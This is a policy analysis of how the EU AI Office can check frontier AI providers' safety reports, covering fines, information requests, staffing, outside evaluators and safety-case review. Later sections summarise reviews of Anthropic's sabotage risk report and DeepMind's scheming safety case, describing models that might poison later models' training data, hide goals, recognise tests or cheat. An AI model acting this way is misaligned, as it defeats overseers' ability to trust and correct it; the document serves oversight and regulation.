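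The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, and this period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information. The period usually ends after ten years at the latest. Signatories must also keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years.

Large fines may take a while. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened several proceedings but imposed no fines in the first year after the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year of AI Act enforcement, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

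When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments made under a code of practice. This is one of the few legal advantages of signing, but the Article doesn't specify how much those commitments should affect the amount.

### How fines support figures that nobody reruns

The AI Office will never rerun every test in every report, but it can give some weight to a figure it hasn't checked if the company would face consequences for getting it wrong.

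The penalty covers negligence as well as lying. If a provider's employee swaps two digits and reports 12 successes instead of 21, the company could be fined for failing to check, even though nobody lied. This gives companies a reason to check their figures before the AI Office does. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advises them to set up legal review and accuracy checks for their answers to formal requests.

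The penalty for false information may not cover everything in a Model Report. The wording of Article 101 could apply to any information a provider supplies, but it comes directly after a reference to Article 91, so a court might limit it to answers to formal requests under that article. A false Model Report might also breach Article 55, but that would be harder to prove than a false answer. The AI Office can avoid this argument by formally requesting the report under Article 91, or at least confirmation of the figures its conclusion depends on.

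A high maximum fine isn't enough to deter false reporting if the AI Office rarely checks. Suppose a provider has a turnover of €10 billion, so its maximum fine is €300 million. If a false figure has a 5% chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most €15 million, which may be less than the company would lose by delaying a release.

The AI Office could raise that chance with little effort through random checks. If it compared a random tenth of reported results with the full records, a company with one false result would have a 10% chance of having it checked, and a company with five would have a 41% chance of having at least one checked. The checks would also give officials some reason to trust the results they didn't check.

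Fines work best for statements that are clearly true or false, such as "We started 40 runs." A company that worries about fines may prefer vaguer claims, such as "our elicitation was state-of-the-art," so officials need to insist on specific answers. Article 101 also covers omissions, through the word "incomplete," but an omission is easier to prove when the question was precise.

The Commission can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

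### Which questions each power can answer

The powers differ in how much they help with the six questions about a Model Report, from completeness to acceptability.

| Tool | Questions it can help to answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Inference; sometimes completeness | The provider can decline or stay vague |
| Follow-up under the Code | Completeness, accuracy and validity, in part | Signatories only; no deadline |
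| Article 91 request | Completeness, accuracy and inference; validity where records show the fault | The provider finds and sends the material |
| Article 92 evaluation | Reproducibility and validity | Needs time, experts and a legal trigger |
| Article 93 measures | None, but the Commission can act on its own view of acceptability | Safeguards require an evaluation first |
| Article 101 fines | None directly, but they make other answers more reliable | Depend on a real chance of detection |

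Running an evaluation is a poor way to check whether a provider reported its results accurately. If a provider reported that its model solved 12 of 40 tasks and the model solved 14 when the AI Office reran them, that wouldn't show whether the provider had counted honestly, because results vary from run to run. Only the provider's records can show that, so officials should decide what they want to find out before choosing between requesting records and running an evaluation.

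### Versions without safeguards, hidden reasoning and weights

Officials would often want a helpful-only version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. The Code's glossary counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, but that definition applies only within the Code, while the Act refers to access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". If the provider's employees use a helpful-only version, the AI Office has a strong claim to it, because the implementing regulation allows access at employee level. If no such version exists, it's unclear whether the provider would have to make one. With the weights, the Commission's experts could try to train the refusals out themselves, but that takes skill and money.

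Companies often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. In an evaluation, the AI Office can ask to see the state of the system during an interaction, which should include the reasoning. Under Article 91, it could also request the reasoning from past tests, if the provider kept it.

Access to weights seemed more doubtful, because Article 92 doesn't name them. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the draft implementing regulation included them, and they stayed in after the consultation. A provider might still argue that the Commission has read "appropriate technical means" too broadly. The regulation also doesn't specify whether the Commission may take a copy of the weights. The Commission probably shouldn't, since thieves could target that copy too, and researchers can study a model's internals on the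 provider's own machines.

### Staff and data outside the EU

Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interviewing employees or visiting offices. The company can choose who speaks for it in a dialogue, and its written answers may differ from what the engineer who ran the test would have said. The AI Office can ask for that engineer's notes, but it has no clear right to question the engineer alone.

Most of the largest providers keep their records outside the EU, but Article 91 requires them to answer wherever their files are. If a company refused, the AI Office couldn't simply collect the files from a data centre in California. It could fine the company based on its worldwide turnover or restrict its model in the EU.

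The Code lets signatories redact Model Reports where national security laws require it, but Article 91 contains no such exception. If the US government classified the results of testing a model for nuclear weapons risks, a provider asked for those results might have to break either American or European law. The AI Office would probably have to go without them, but could ask the provider to state that the test exists.

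### Trade secrets

Article 78 of the Act protects confidential information, and Recital 167 lists intellectual property and trade secrets among the interests authorities should protect. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the result as a system in which more sensitive information goes to a narrower audience, under confidentiality.

Article 91 has no exemption for trade secrets, so secrecy limits what the AI Office can pass on more than what it can read. A critic writing on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) thinks the system favours companies, arguing that regulators have to meet a strict test of necessity that the Act doesn't define, while companies can claim trade secrecy with little evidence. The critic's worry about delay is reasonable, but once proceedings for a fine have begun, the Commission can make companies justify their confidentiality claims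 document by document. If they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential.

Confidentiality causes a different problem when the AI Office compares companies. Suppose the AI Office tells the invented provider that its 50% tier is much laxer than its competitors' tiers, and cites their Frameworks as evidence. The provider has a right to defend itself, and the implementing regulation normally lets a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the unredacted file on its behalf. They may not pass anything on to the provider, and the Commission can withhold documents in exceptional circumstances. Competitors may still dislike this access, and the AI Office might prefer to rely on published system cards where it can.

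### Complaints and whistleblowers

All these powers depend to some degree on the AI Office knowing what to ask, and people other than the provider can help it decide. Companies that build their own products on a model, called downstream providers, have a right to complain if they think the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. They see how the model behaves in ordinary use, so they might notice that it regularly does something its provider claims to have prevented. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must identify themselves and give reasons, and should add evidence where possible. Some may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

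Other outsiders have no equivalent channel. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. An independent researcher who found a dangerous capability the provider had missed could still write to the AI Office or try to interest the Scientific Panel.

Insiders can report anonymously to the AI Office through a whistleblower tool it launched in November 2025. The tool is open to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Officials can ask them further questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. An insider is probably the best source for the omissions that are hardest to find, such as results from a second set of tasks on which the model did much better. An insider could tell the AI Office that those results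 exist, and the Office could then ask for them specifically in an Article 91 request.

EU law has protected these whistleblowers against retaliation since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), though this may be of little help to an engineer in San Francisco. The Code mentions not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

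If leaked documents end up in the file for a fine, the provider's outside lawyers may be able to read them, and the details might show who sent them. The AI Office would usually do better to use a leak to decide what to request, and build its case on the records the provider then has to hand over.

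## The AI Office's staff, its experts and outside evaluators

Demanding transcripts, rerunning tests and following up whistleblowers' tips all require staff. The AI Office had about 145 people when enforcement began in August 2026, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Many of them do other work, such as promoting AI innovation and helping member states apply the rest of the AI Act. Unit A3, one of the Office's six, supervises the models with systemic risk, so its staff are mainly responsible for checking Model Reports. National authorities can't share this work, because the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

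### The unit that checks the reports

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in A3 in late July, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relied on Politico, gave 37. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for tech sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 staff. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

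AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. If they had all joined A3, the unit would have doubled, which seems unlikely. The total of 145, given a few days later, is barely higher than the "more than 140" Virkkunen had already given, and the European Commission's announcement of 3 August doesn't mention new posts. AP called the 38 a new team, but the number is so close to the size of A3 that it may describe the existing unit. The Financial Express repeated AP's figure.

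The 38 could also be part of an older hiring plan. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement of the AI Act and manage a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for trying out AI systems. People hired for those tasks might never see a Model Report. Until the Commission clarifies the number, about 40 people is the safer assumption for A3.

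Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of A3 today. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Christoph adds that the Commission team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. The AI Office is also taking on new duties, such as supervising AI systems whose provider makes the underlying model.

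Hiring has been slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales can't match AI industry salaries. A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, the director of the whole Office, also ran it. Matthieu Delescluse took over in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU telecoms and technology policy, but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal. In August, the Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, had become the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. His job includes supporting its work on model testing and evaluation, and he may well improve the choice of tests, but the Office still needs more staff to run them.

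### The comparison with the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started with £100 million, while the AI Office started with €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025.

An opinion piece in the European Business Review from early 2025 put AISI's staff at over 150 and the AI Office's at around 85, of whom only about 30 were working on implementing the AI Act. That ratio may have changed since. Euronews (2025) reported that the AI Office planned to grow from 100 to 140 full-time positions by the end of that year, and it seems to have roughly done so.

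AISI has no law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on research and testing. The AI Office's staff also have to write formal decisions that will survive a challenge in court, which leaves less time for tests. But AISI can't fine a company for refusing it access to a model.

### How much work the reports create

Model Reports are confidential, but companies announce their models, so the number of reports can be estimated. Over the past year or so, OpenAI has released at least four models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol) and Anthropic at least five (Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1). Anthropic's Fable models don't add to the count, because its *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. The list leaves out smaller and intermediate versions, so ten new models a year from these two companies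 is a cautious assumption.

Suppose that each of the other providers releases two models with systemic risk a year. The experts who wrote the Code expected 5 to 15 providers in total, though some, like Meta, may not sign. Each provider also owes up to two six-monthly updates a year. Suppose that the exemptions remove half of these.

The staff time is more of a guess. Suppose that reading a new report takes 25 staff days: five for a specialist in each of the four compulsory risks, and five for someone who checks the argument as a whole. An update takes ten. For a rerun of one evaluation suite, the Code's figure of 20 business days is a guide, since it covers designing or adapting the test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. With three people, that comes to 60 staff days. If an official works 200 days a year, the AI Office would need this many full-time staff:

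| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| New models a year | 16 | 26 | 36 |
| Updates a year | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Staff to read every report and update | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Staff to rerun one suite for each new model | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Staff to rerun four suites for each new model, one per compulsory risk | 19 | 31 | 43 |

A unit of about 40 can therefore read everything. Even if reading took four times as long as assumed, it would occupy only about 15 people in the middle case. The unit could also rerun one suite per model, but rerunning one for every compulsory risk would occupy most of its staff. They also have to read providers' Frameworks, follow up incidents, talk to companies and prepare formal requests.

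Computing costs vary even more. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI limited the cyber tasks in its tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to 2.5 million tokens each, but used up to 100 million in experiments. Rerunning the invented provider's 40 cyber-attack tasks a dozen times each would take up to 1.2 billion tokens at the lower limit and 48 billion at the higher. At an assumed €10 per million tokens, that would cost up to €12,000 or €480,000.

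Running four suites on each of 26 models would cost about €1.2 million at the lower limit and €50 million at the higher one, which is more than the AI Office's entire €46.5 million. The provider might supply some of the computing. AISI found that the lower limit understates what the models can do, especially the newest ones, so a low score from a rerun at that limit wouldn't be good evidence that a model is below a tier.

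The AI Office therefore has to choose which models to rerun tests on. It should probably start with models that score close to a tier, and models above a tier that depend on a single safeguard. The work will also come in bursts. Anthropic and OpenAI released Mythos 5.1 and Astra within two days of each other in September, and officials who began a 20-day test on each would have finished about a month after the models came into use.

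### Knowledge the unit may lack

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires providers' evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant risk. Its examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field, or having designed a published and widely used evaluation method. An official who wants to question such a team's work needs similar knowledge.

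A unit with many cybersecurity specialists is well placed to check the 40 cyber-attack tasks, but testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires different specialists. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, but this support also concerns cyber risk.

Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology has warned the Commission not to devote all its supervisory resources to cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines, according to Dagens PS. Her warning also applies to hiring, because harmful manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks and judging a test of it takes expertise in persuasion and public opinion, which few cybersecurity specialists have.

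### The Scientific Panel

The 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel could fill some of these gaps. The Panel, which also supports the national authorities, had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, which can prompt the AI Office to evaluate a model. The Commission can appoint Panel members as evaluators, so a biologist on the Panel could read about a model and then test it, if the AI Office wanted that.

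The Panel only advises, and it has to go through the Commission to get documents from a provider. Under the Code, providers send Model Reports to the AI Office, not to the Panel, so unless officials share them, Panel members have to rely on system cards and published research. They could easily miss a problem that appears only in the confidential report, and the AI Office would then not get their advice on it.

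The Panel's time is also limited. If each of its 60 members could spare ten days a year, they would add 600 days of work, about as much as three full-time officials. That would help with difficult judgements, such as whether a 50% tier makes sense, but would cover only ten reruns of an evaluation suite. Christoph also points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, so the AI Office, the Panel and the providers may all be looking for the same people.

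### When providers have to bring in outsiders

Appendix 3.5 requires the provider to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. These evaluators are outside both the company and the AI Office. There are two exceptions to the requirement.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk. The other is for a provider that failed to appoint any qualified evaluators. The provider must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

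This second exception could become common, because there are so few qualified evaluators. A provider might also fail to find one because it offered too little money, too little time or unattractive terms. The Code doesn't mention terms, so officials should ask for the text of the call, the dates, the names of everyone the provider contacted and their reasons for declining. They can check all this without technical knowledge. They can also check whether the safety margin is larger than it would have been with an outside evaluator. If the invented provider had found no evaluator and still claimed the same margin of 20 percentage points, it would have to explain why the extra uncertainty made no difference.

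The provider chooses the evaluator. Qualified evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, protect their information properly, and agree to keep commercial secrets if they need to see them. They get the same conditions as the provider's own teams under Appendix 3.4, subject to security requirements. Where appropriate, these include access to the model's written reasoning and internal activations, the system prompt, the test sets and earlier evaluation results.

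The provider also mustn't store or analyse what evaluators type into the model, or what it answers, without their express permission.

The evaluators' reports go into the Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A contract that the provider drafted could therefore keep a report from the AI Office. The Office could still demand the report from the provider under Article 91, but it would first have to know that the report exists. To guard against this, it could ask every provider to list the outside evaluations it commissioned, including any that ended early.

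### What an outside test adds

An outside evaluation does little to confirm the provider's own figures. An evaluator that runs its own tests won't learn whether the invented provider's model really solved 12 of the 40 tasks. But the evaluator has its own records, so the AI Office can compare them with the provider's account of the outside test. The evaluator may never see the confidential Model Report, in which case it couldn't correct a misleading summary in it.

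For example, Anthropic considers the risk from automating AI research low, and writes that METR's external testing of Mythos 5.1 was "consistent with" this view. That may well be true, but the phrase could cover a wide range of findings. METR also backed OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR's estimates for that model differed by a factor of more than 20. An official would need METR's report to see how firmly its findings on Mythos 5.1 supported Anthropic's conclusion.

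Outside evaluators can check whether a provider's result is reproducible only by repeating its test, and they need the provider's tasks and settings to do that. Appendix 3.4 entitles them to test sets where appropriate, but the Code doesn't require anyone to repeat a test.

Outside evaluators help most with validity, because their tests don't share the provider's blind spots. In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported on a newer version of the model. AISI tested it on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to break into, and it outperformed the earlier version. According to Shah, the new version completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A figure in a Model Report can therefore go out of date even if the model's name stays the same, so officials should check which version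 each result comes from.

Outside tests can also be too weak. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days to test Astra. An evaluator with too little time or computing power will tend to find less, and a provider can present the result as independent confirmation that its model is below a tier. Before giving any weight to a reassuring outside result, officials should compare the evaluator's conditions with the list in Appendix 3.4.

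Because the provider chooses its evaluator, evaluators who hope for more work may hesitate to publish harsh findings, even if they are financially independent of it in the Code's sense. A provider can also pick a qualified evaluator whose methods favor its model.

### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cited the Financial Times, Anthropic did not give AISI access before the release but did give it to similar American organisations. AISI had never before been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Days later, AISI's tests of OpenAI's Astra showed that AISI could still test the most advanced models when companies let it.

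Anthropic hasn't confirmed why it refused Britain access to its new AI model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected the US government had asked for the decision, but had no confirmation. The suspicion has some background, since the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. AISI had also recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Nothing public shows that this played a part, but a provider that can choose its evaluators could drop one after an unwelcome report without anyone outside knowing why.

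By 25 September, there were reports that AISI would not get to test further models from Anthropic or OpenAI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

Leaving AISI out probably doesn't breach Appendix 3.5, which gives no particular evaluator the right to test a model. METR tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic may have used other outside evaluators.

The AI Office is in a stronger position than AISI because it can compel access, at least to models on the EU market. A provider might keep a restricted model off that market and argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to it. That argument would be difficult to make for Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, since the two are the same model. The AI Office could demand to test the model without Fable's extra safeguards. It would have much more difficulty getting access to a model that exists only in a restricted version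 for American customers.

### Embedded teams and more capacity

Hungary has proposed an EU Frontier AI Safety Team, whose experts would work alongside companies as they develop and test a model. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the experts could assess risks and slow or stop development of a model they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, the minister behind the proposal, argues that companies' voluntary promises aren't enough. Hungary wants evaluators who have been vetted and given security clearance in advance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

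Embedded officials would be the best remedy for missing results. They could see which tests the company started, including the second set of tasks left out of the report. They could also talk to the engineers who ran the tests, without needing an investigation. AP reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, though Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interviews.

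Placing three people at each of ten providers would take 30 staff, three-quarters of the present unit. After a year in a company's office, they might start to see things as the company does, so the AI Office would have to rotate them. The power to stop development goes beyond anything the AI Act clearly gives the Commission, so it would probably need new legislation. Most of the laboratories are in the United States, where the EU can't simply place officials in a private company. Martino Lena accepts that access is necessary but thinks it is only a first step while companies set their own criteria.

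Companies could bring in outside evaluators sooner, as Anthropic has promised to do. No law has to change, so the evaluators could start within months, and they might see more than an official could demand. But the company would choose them, set the terms and be free to end the arrangement. It would also decide whether the AI Office saw the results, except where the Code or a formal request required it to share them. If the AI Office were already in a dispute with a provider over a systemic risk, it could ask the provider to offer embedded evaluators as a commitment, which the Commission can make legally binding. The provider could then no longer withdraw, and the commitment could give the evaluators a right to report directly to the AI Office.

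In an open letter to the EU's heads of government in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example on computing power and evaluation results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Finland and Estonia have also called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

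This is the most practical of the proposals because the least demanding kind of verification needs very few people. Suppose each report contains 40 results, and officials compare a random tenth of them with the provider's full records, spending two staff days on each result. In the middle case, that would take 288 staff days a year, or about one and a half officials. They wouldn't need to run a model or wait for new legislation, and they could start with the records for reports the AI Office already has.

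## Whether an argued conclusion is easier to check than raw results

Comparing a sample of reported results with the provider's records would show only whether the figures are accurate. Officials also have to judge the provider's argument that the risk is acceptable given those figures. A unit of about 40 people has limited time, so it matters whether officials learn more per hour from checking the argument or the data.

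Suppose the invented provider sends the AI Office a two-page argument about its cyber tests and a folder of raw results. In the argument, the provider claims that the model solved 12 of 40 tasks, that the tasks resemble real attacks, that a model that solves fewer than half of them couldn't do large-scale harm, and that a margin of 20 percentage points covers any weakness in the testing. The folder contains the 40 transcripts, the scoring code and the settings, without commentary.

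### What an official can see in each

The official learns from the argument what the provider thinks the test shows. They can't tell from the folder of 40 hacking attempts alone whether the provider takes them as evidence about what a beginner could do with the model or about what a criminal gang could do. Once the provider commits to a claim, the official can look for evidence against it.

Missing steps are also easier to see in an argument than in raw results. To conclude that 12 of 40 is acceptable, the provider needs a premise about how the tasks relate to real attacks. If it omits that premise, the official can spot the gap without opening a transcript. The gap wouldn't show in a folder of transcripts alone, because a transcript isn't a step towards any particular conclusion. The provider also has to name the conditions under which its justification would fail, so officials know what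 to watch for after release.

With the folder, on the other hand, the official can rescore the results, which isn't possible from a paragraph alone. Counting the refusals differently, for example, might show that the model is above the tier, contradicting the provider. The provider's wording also matters less. "The model failed most of the tasks" and "the model solved nearly a third of the tasks" both describe 12 successes in 40 but leave different impressions. Someone who reads the transcripts doesn't have to rely on either.

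Readers of the data can also reach their own conclusions. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives this as a reason for requiring random samples, which should "facilitate independent interpretation" of the results.

The provider can still shape the data by choosing the tasks, and rescoring wouldn't reveal that it had picked easy or irrelevant ones. The argument also depends on claims that no one can settle by reading transcripts, such as the claim that a model scoring below 50% couldn't do large-scale harm.

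### How well readers spot flaws in arguments

The case for an argued conclusion depends on readers noticing missing steps. Industries such as rail and air traffic control are a good place to test whether they do, because engineers there have written safety cases for many years. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two team members independently read three industrial safety cases and mark faulty reasoning. They then compared their findings and agreed on which complaints were justified.

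| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Flaws in total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 (one later dropped) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The overlap in the first row understates how much the reviewers agreed, because one faulty inference recurred throughout that safety case and reviewer A flagged it only a few times, while reviewer B flagged it every time. Still, the two often noticed different things. Each found two instances of ambiguous or misleading language in that safety case, but not the same two.

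Reviewers agreed least on omissions. Across the three safety cases, they recorded five omissions of key evidence, each noticed by only one reviewer. An argument may in principle make missing steps visible, but a single careful reader can easily miss them.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws both readers missed. If the two work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, the total is roughly A's count times B's count, divided by the number they share. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. For the European airspace case, that gives 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 flaws, of which the reviewers found 14. The estimate is rough because some flaws are easier to find than others. Still, the AI Office could have two officials read a justification separately, and a small overlap between their findings would suggest that both had missed many flaws.

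This exercise was small and uncontrolled. Nobody knew beforehand how many flaws the safety cases contained, so the readers' detection rate is unknown. Both readers were looking for fallacies, which ordinary reviewers may not do.

A reader of Model Reports would recognise some of the flaws. The aircraft case gave four statements to support its claim that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of them showed only that someone had specified parts of the training. A provider could similarly describe its elicitation at length without giving any reason to think that it worked.

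*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested a language model as a reviewer on 33 deliberately flawed descriptions of research designs. The model caught 86% to 91% of the flaws in what the descriptions stated but only five of the 11 omissions (45%). When it missed an omission, it usually marked the point as unknown instead of approving it, and an official could then ask the provider about that point.

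Other results are less encouraging. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) introduced faulty logic into papers and found that automatic reviewers failed to detect it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested language models on safety cases and similar arguments, and treats the models as assistants to human reviewers, not replacements.

None of these studies compared readers given an argument with readers given the data behind it, and none used arguments about AI safety. They show that readers miss a lot in arguments, but not whether the same readers would have missed more in raw transcripts.

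To test whether an argued conclusion is easier to check than raw results, the AI Office could take a few old Model Reports for which it holds the records, plant a flaw in each, and give half the readers the justification and the other half the records. *Tampered ML* (2026) used a similar design to test whether language models notice flaws in machine-learning experiments. The researchers planted a realistic flaw in a published experiment, then showed human reviewers both versions and asked which was sounder. The reviewers learned what the flaw was only after answering, and then judged whether it was fair and consequential. Without that step, readers could be marked down for missing a change that experts don't consider a flaw. With 20 officials in each group, the AI Office could detect only large differences, but a large difference is what would justify changing how its staff spend their time.

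### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

In February 2026, Anthropic sent METR its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. It concerned the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible". It went through eight ways in which sabotage could happen, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and gave four general reasons for its conclusion:

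- Its training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of its own.
- Its tests had found no evidence of such goals.
- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
- The model was too limited to carry out an ambitious plan under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic let METR read the unredacted report, including five passages the public can't see, and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR had the system card and some results from its own tests. It doesn't list transcripts from Anthropic's tests among the material it received, so it was in much the same position as an official with a complete Model Report and a cooperative provider.

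METR agreed with the conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning. It was uncertain about the third reason, because the model might recognise artificial tests and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how that would affect the results. It also thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own, mainly a survey of 16 employees.

METR found its problems in several places:

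| Problem | Where METR found it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic no longer listed, as a condition of its argument, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale | Anthropic's previous sabotage report |
| Anthropic didn't explain why poisoned data would "struggle to compete" with ordinary training | The argument itself |
| Anthropic overstated the result of the staff survey | The system card |
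| A test of whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems | A private message from Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 seemed to cheat more often than its predecessor | METR's own tests |

METR needed only the texts of the arguments for the first two, but more detailed records or new tests for the other three. In the survey, for example, Anthropic's argument included only the unanimous final result, that none of the 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. The system card showed that three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

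The problems with the side-task test probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An official who finds one bad figure in a Model Report should likewise be slightly more inclined to expect errors in the rest of it.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Both significant objections concerned how Anthropic argued its case, and in one METR had asked it to specify which capabilities sabotage would require. METR kept its objection that the model may recognise tests. A provider can often fix its reasoning by rewriting a section, but better evidence requires new experiments, so an argument may improve under review much faster than the evidence for it.

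METR's confidence in the conclusion also came partly from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents, not only from Anthropic's reasons. The AI Office wouldn't have that evidence on the day a model is released, when it may have to form its first view of a Model Report.

The arrangement depended on Anthropic's goodwill. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic veto publication of the review, though METR reports that only one minor point was rephrased. METR wants to limit the veto to redactions. For its first review, in 2025, METR also interviewed key employees, which the AI Office has no clear right to do. Anthropic largely agreed with that review, but its report team didn't endorse every concern and published without waiting for a consensus. In a regulatory case, the AI Office would have to decide which remaining disagreements mattered.

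### How long a thorough review takes

METR sent its draft review two weeks after receiving the report. A more systematic review of another developer's argument took much longer.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a grasp of its own circumstances, to do that. It concluded from its tests that Gemini didn't meet these requirements.

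In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case as if a release depended on it, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it that way. They found that DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" or specified whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

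They also found counterexamples to the claim about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth. The people involved had privileged access, and the ordinary controls failed. A model with the same access might not need stealth either.

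This is good evidence for the value of arguments. The reviewers found the weak premise by reading the safety case and thinking about past accidents, and they could not have found it in any transcript of Gemini's tests. If DeepMind had published only its test results, nobody outside the company would have known the premise.

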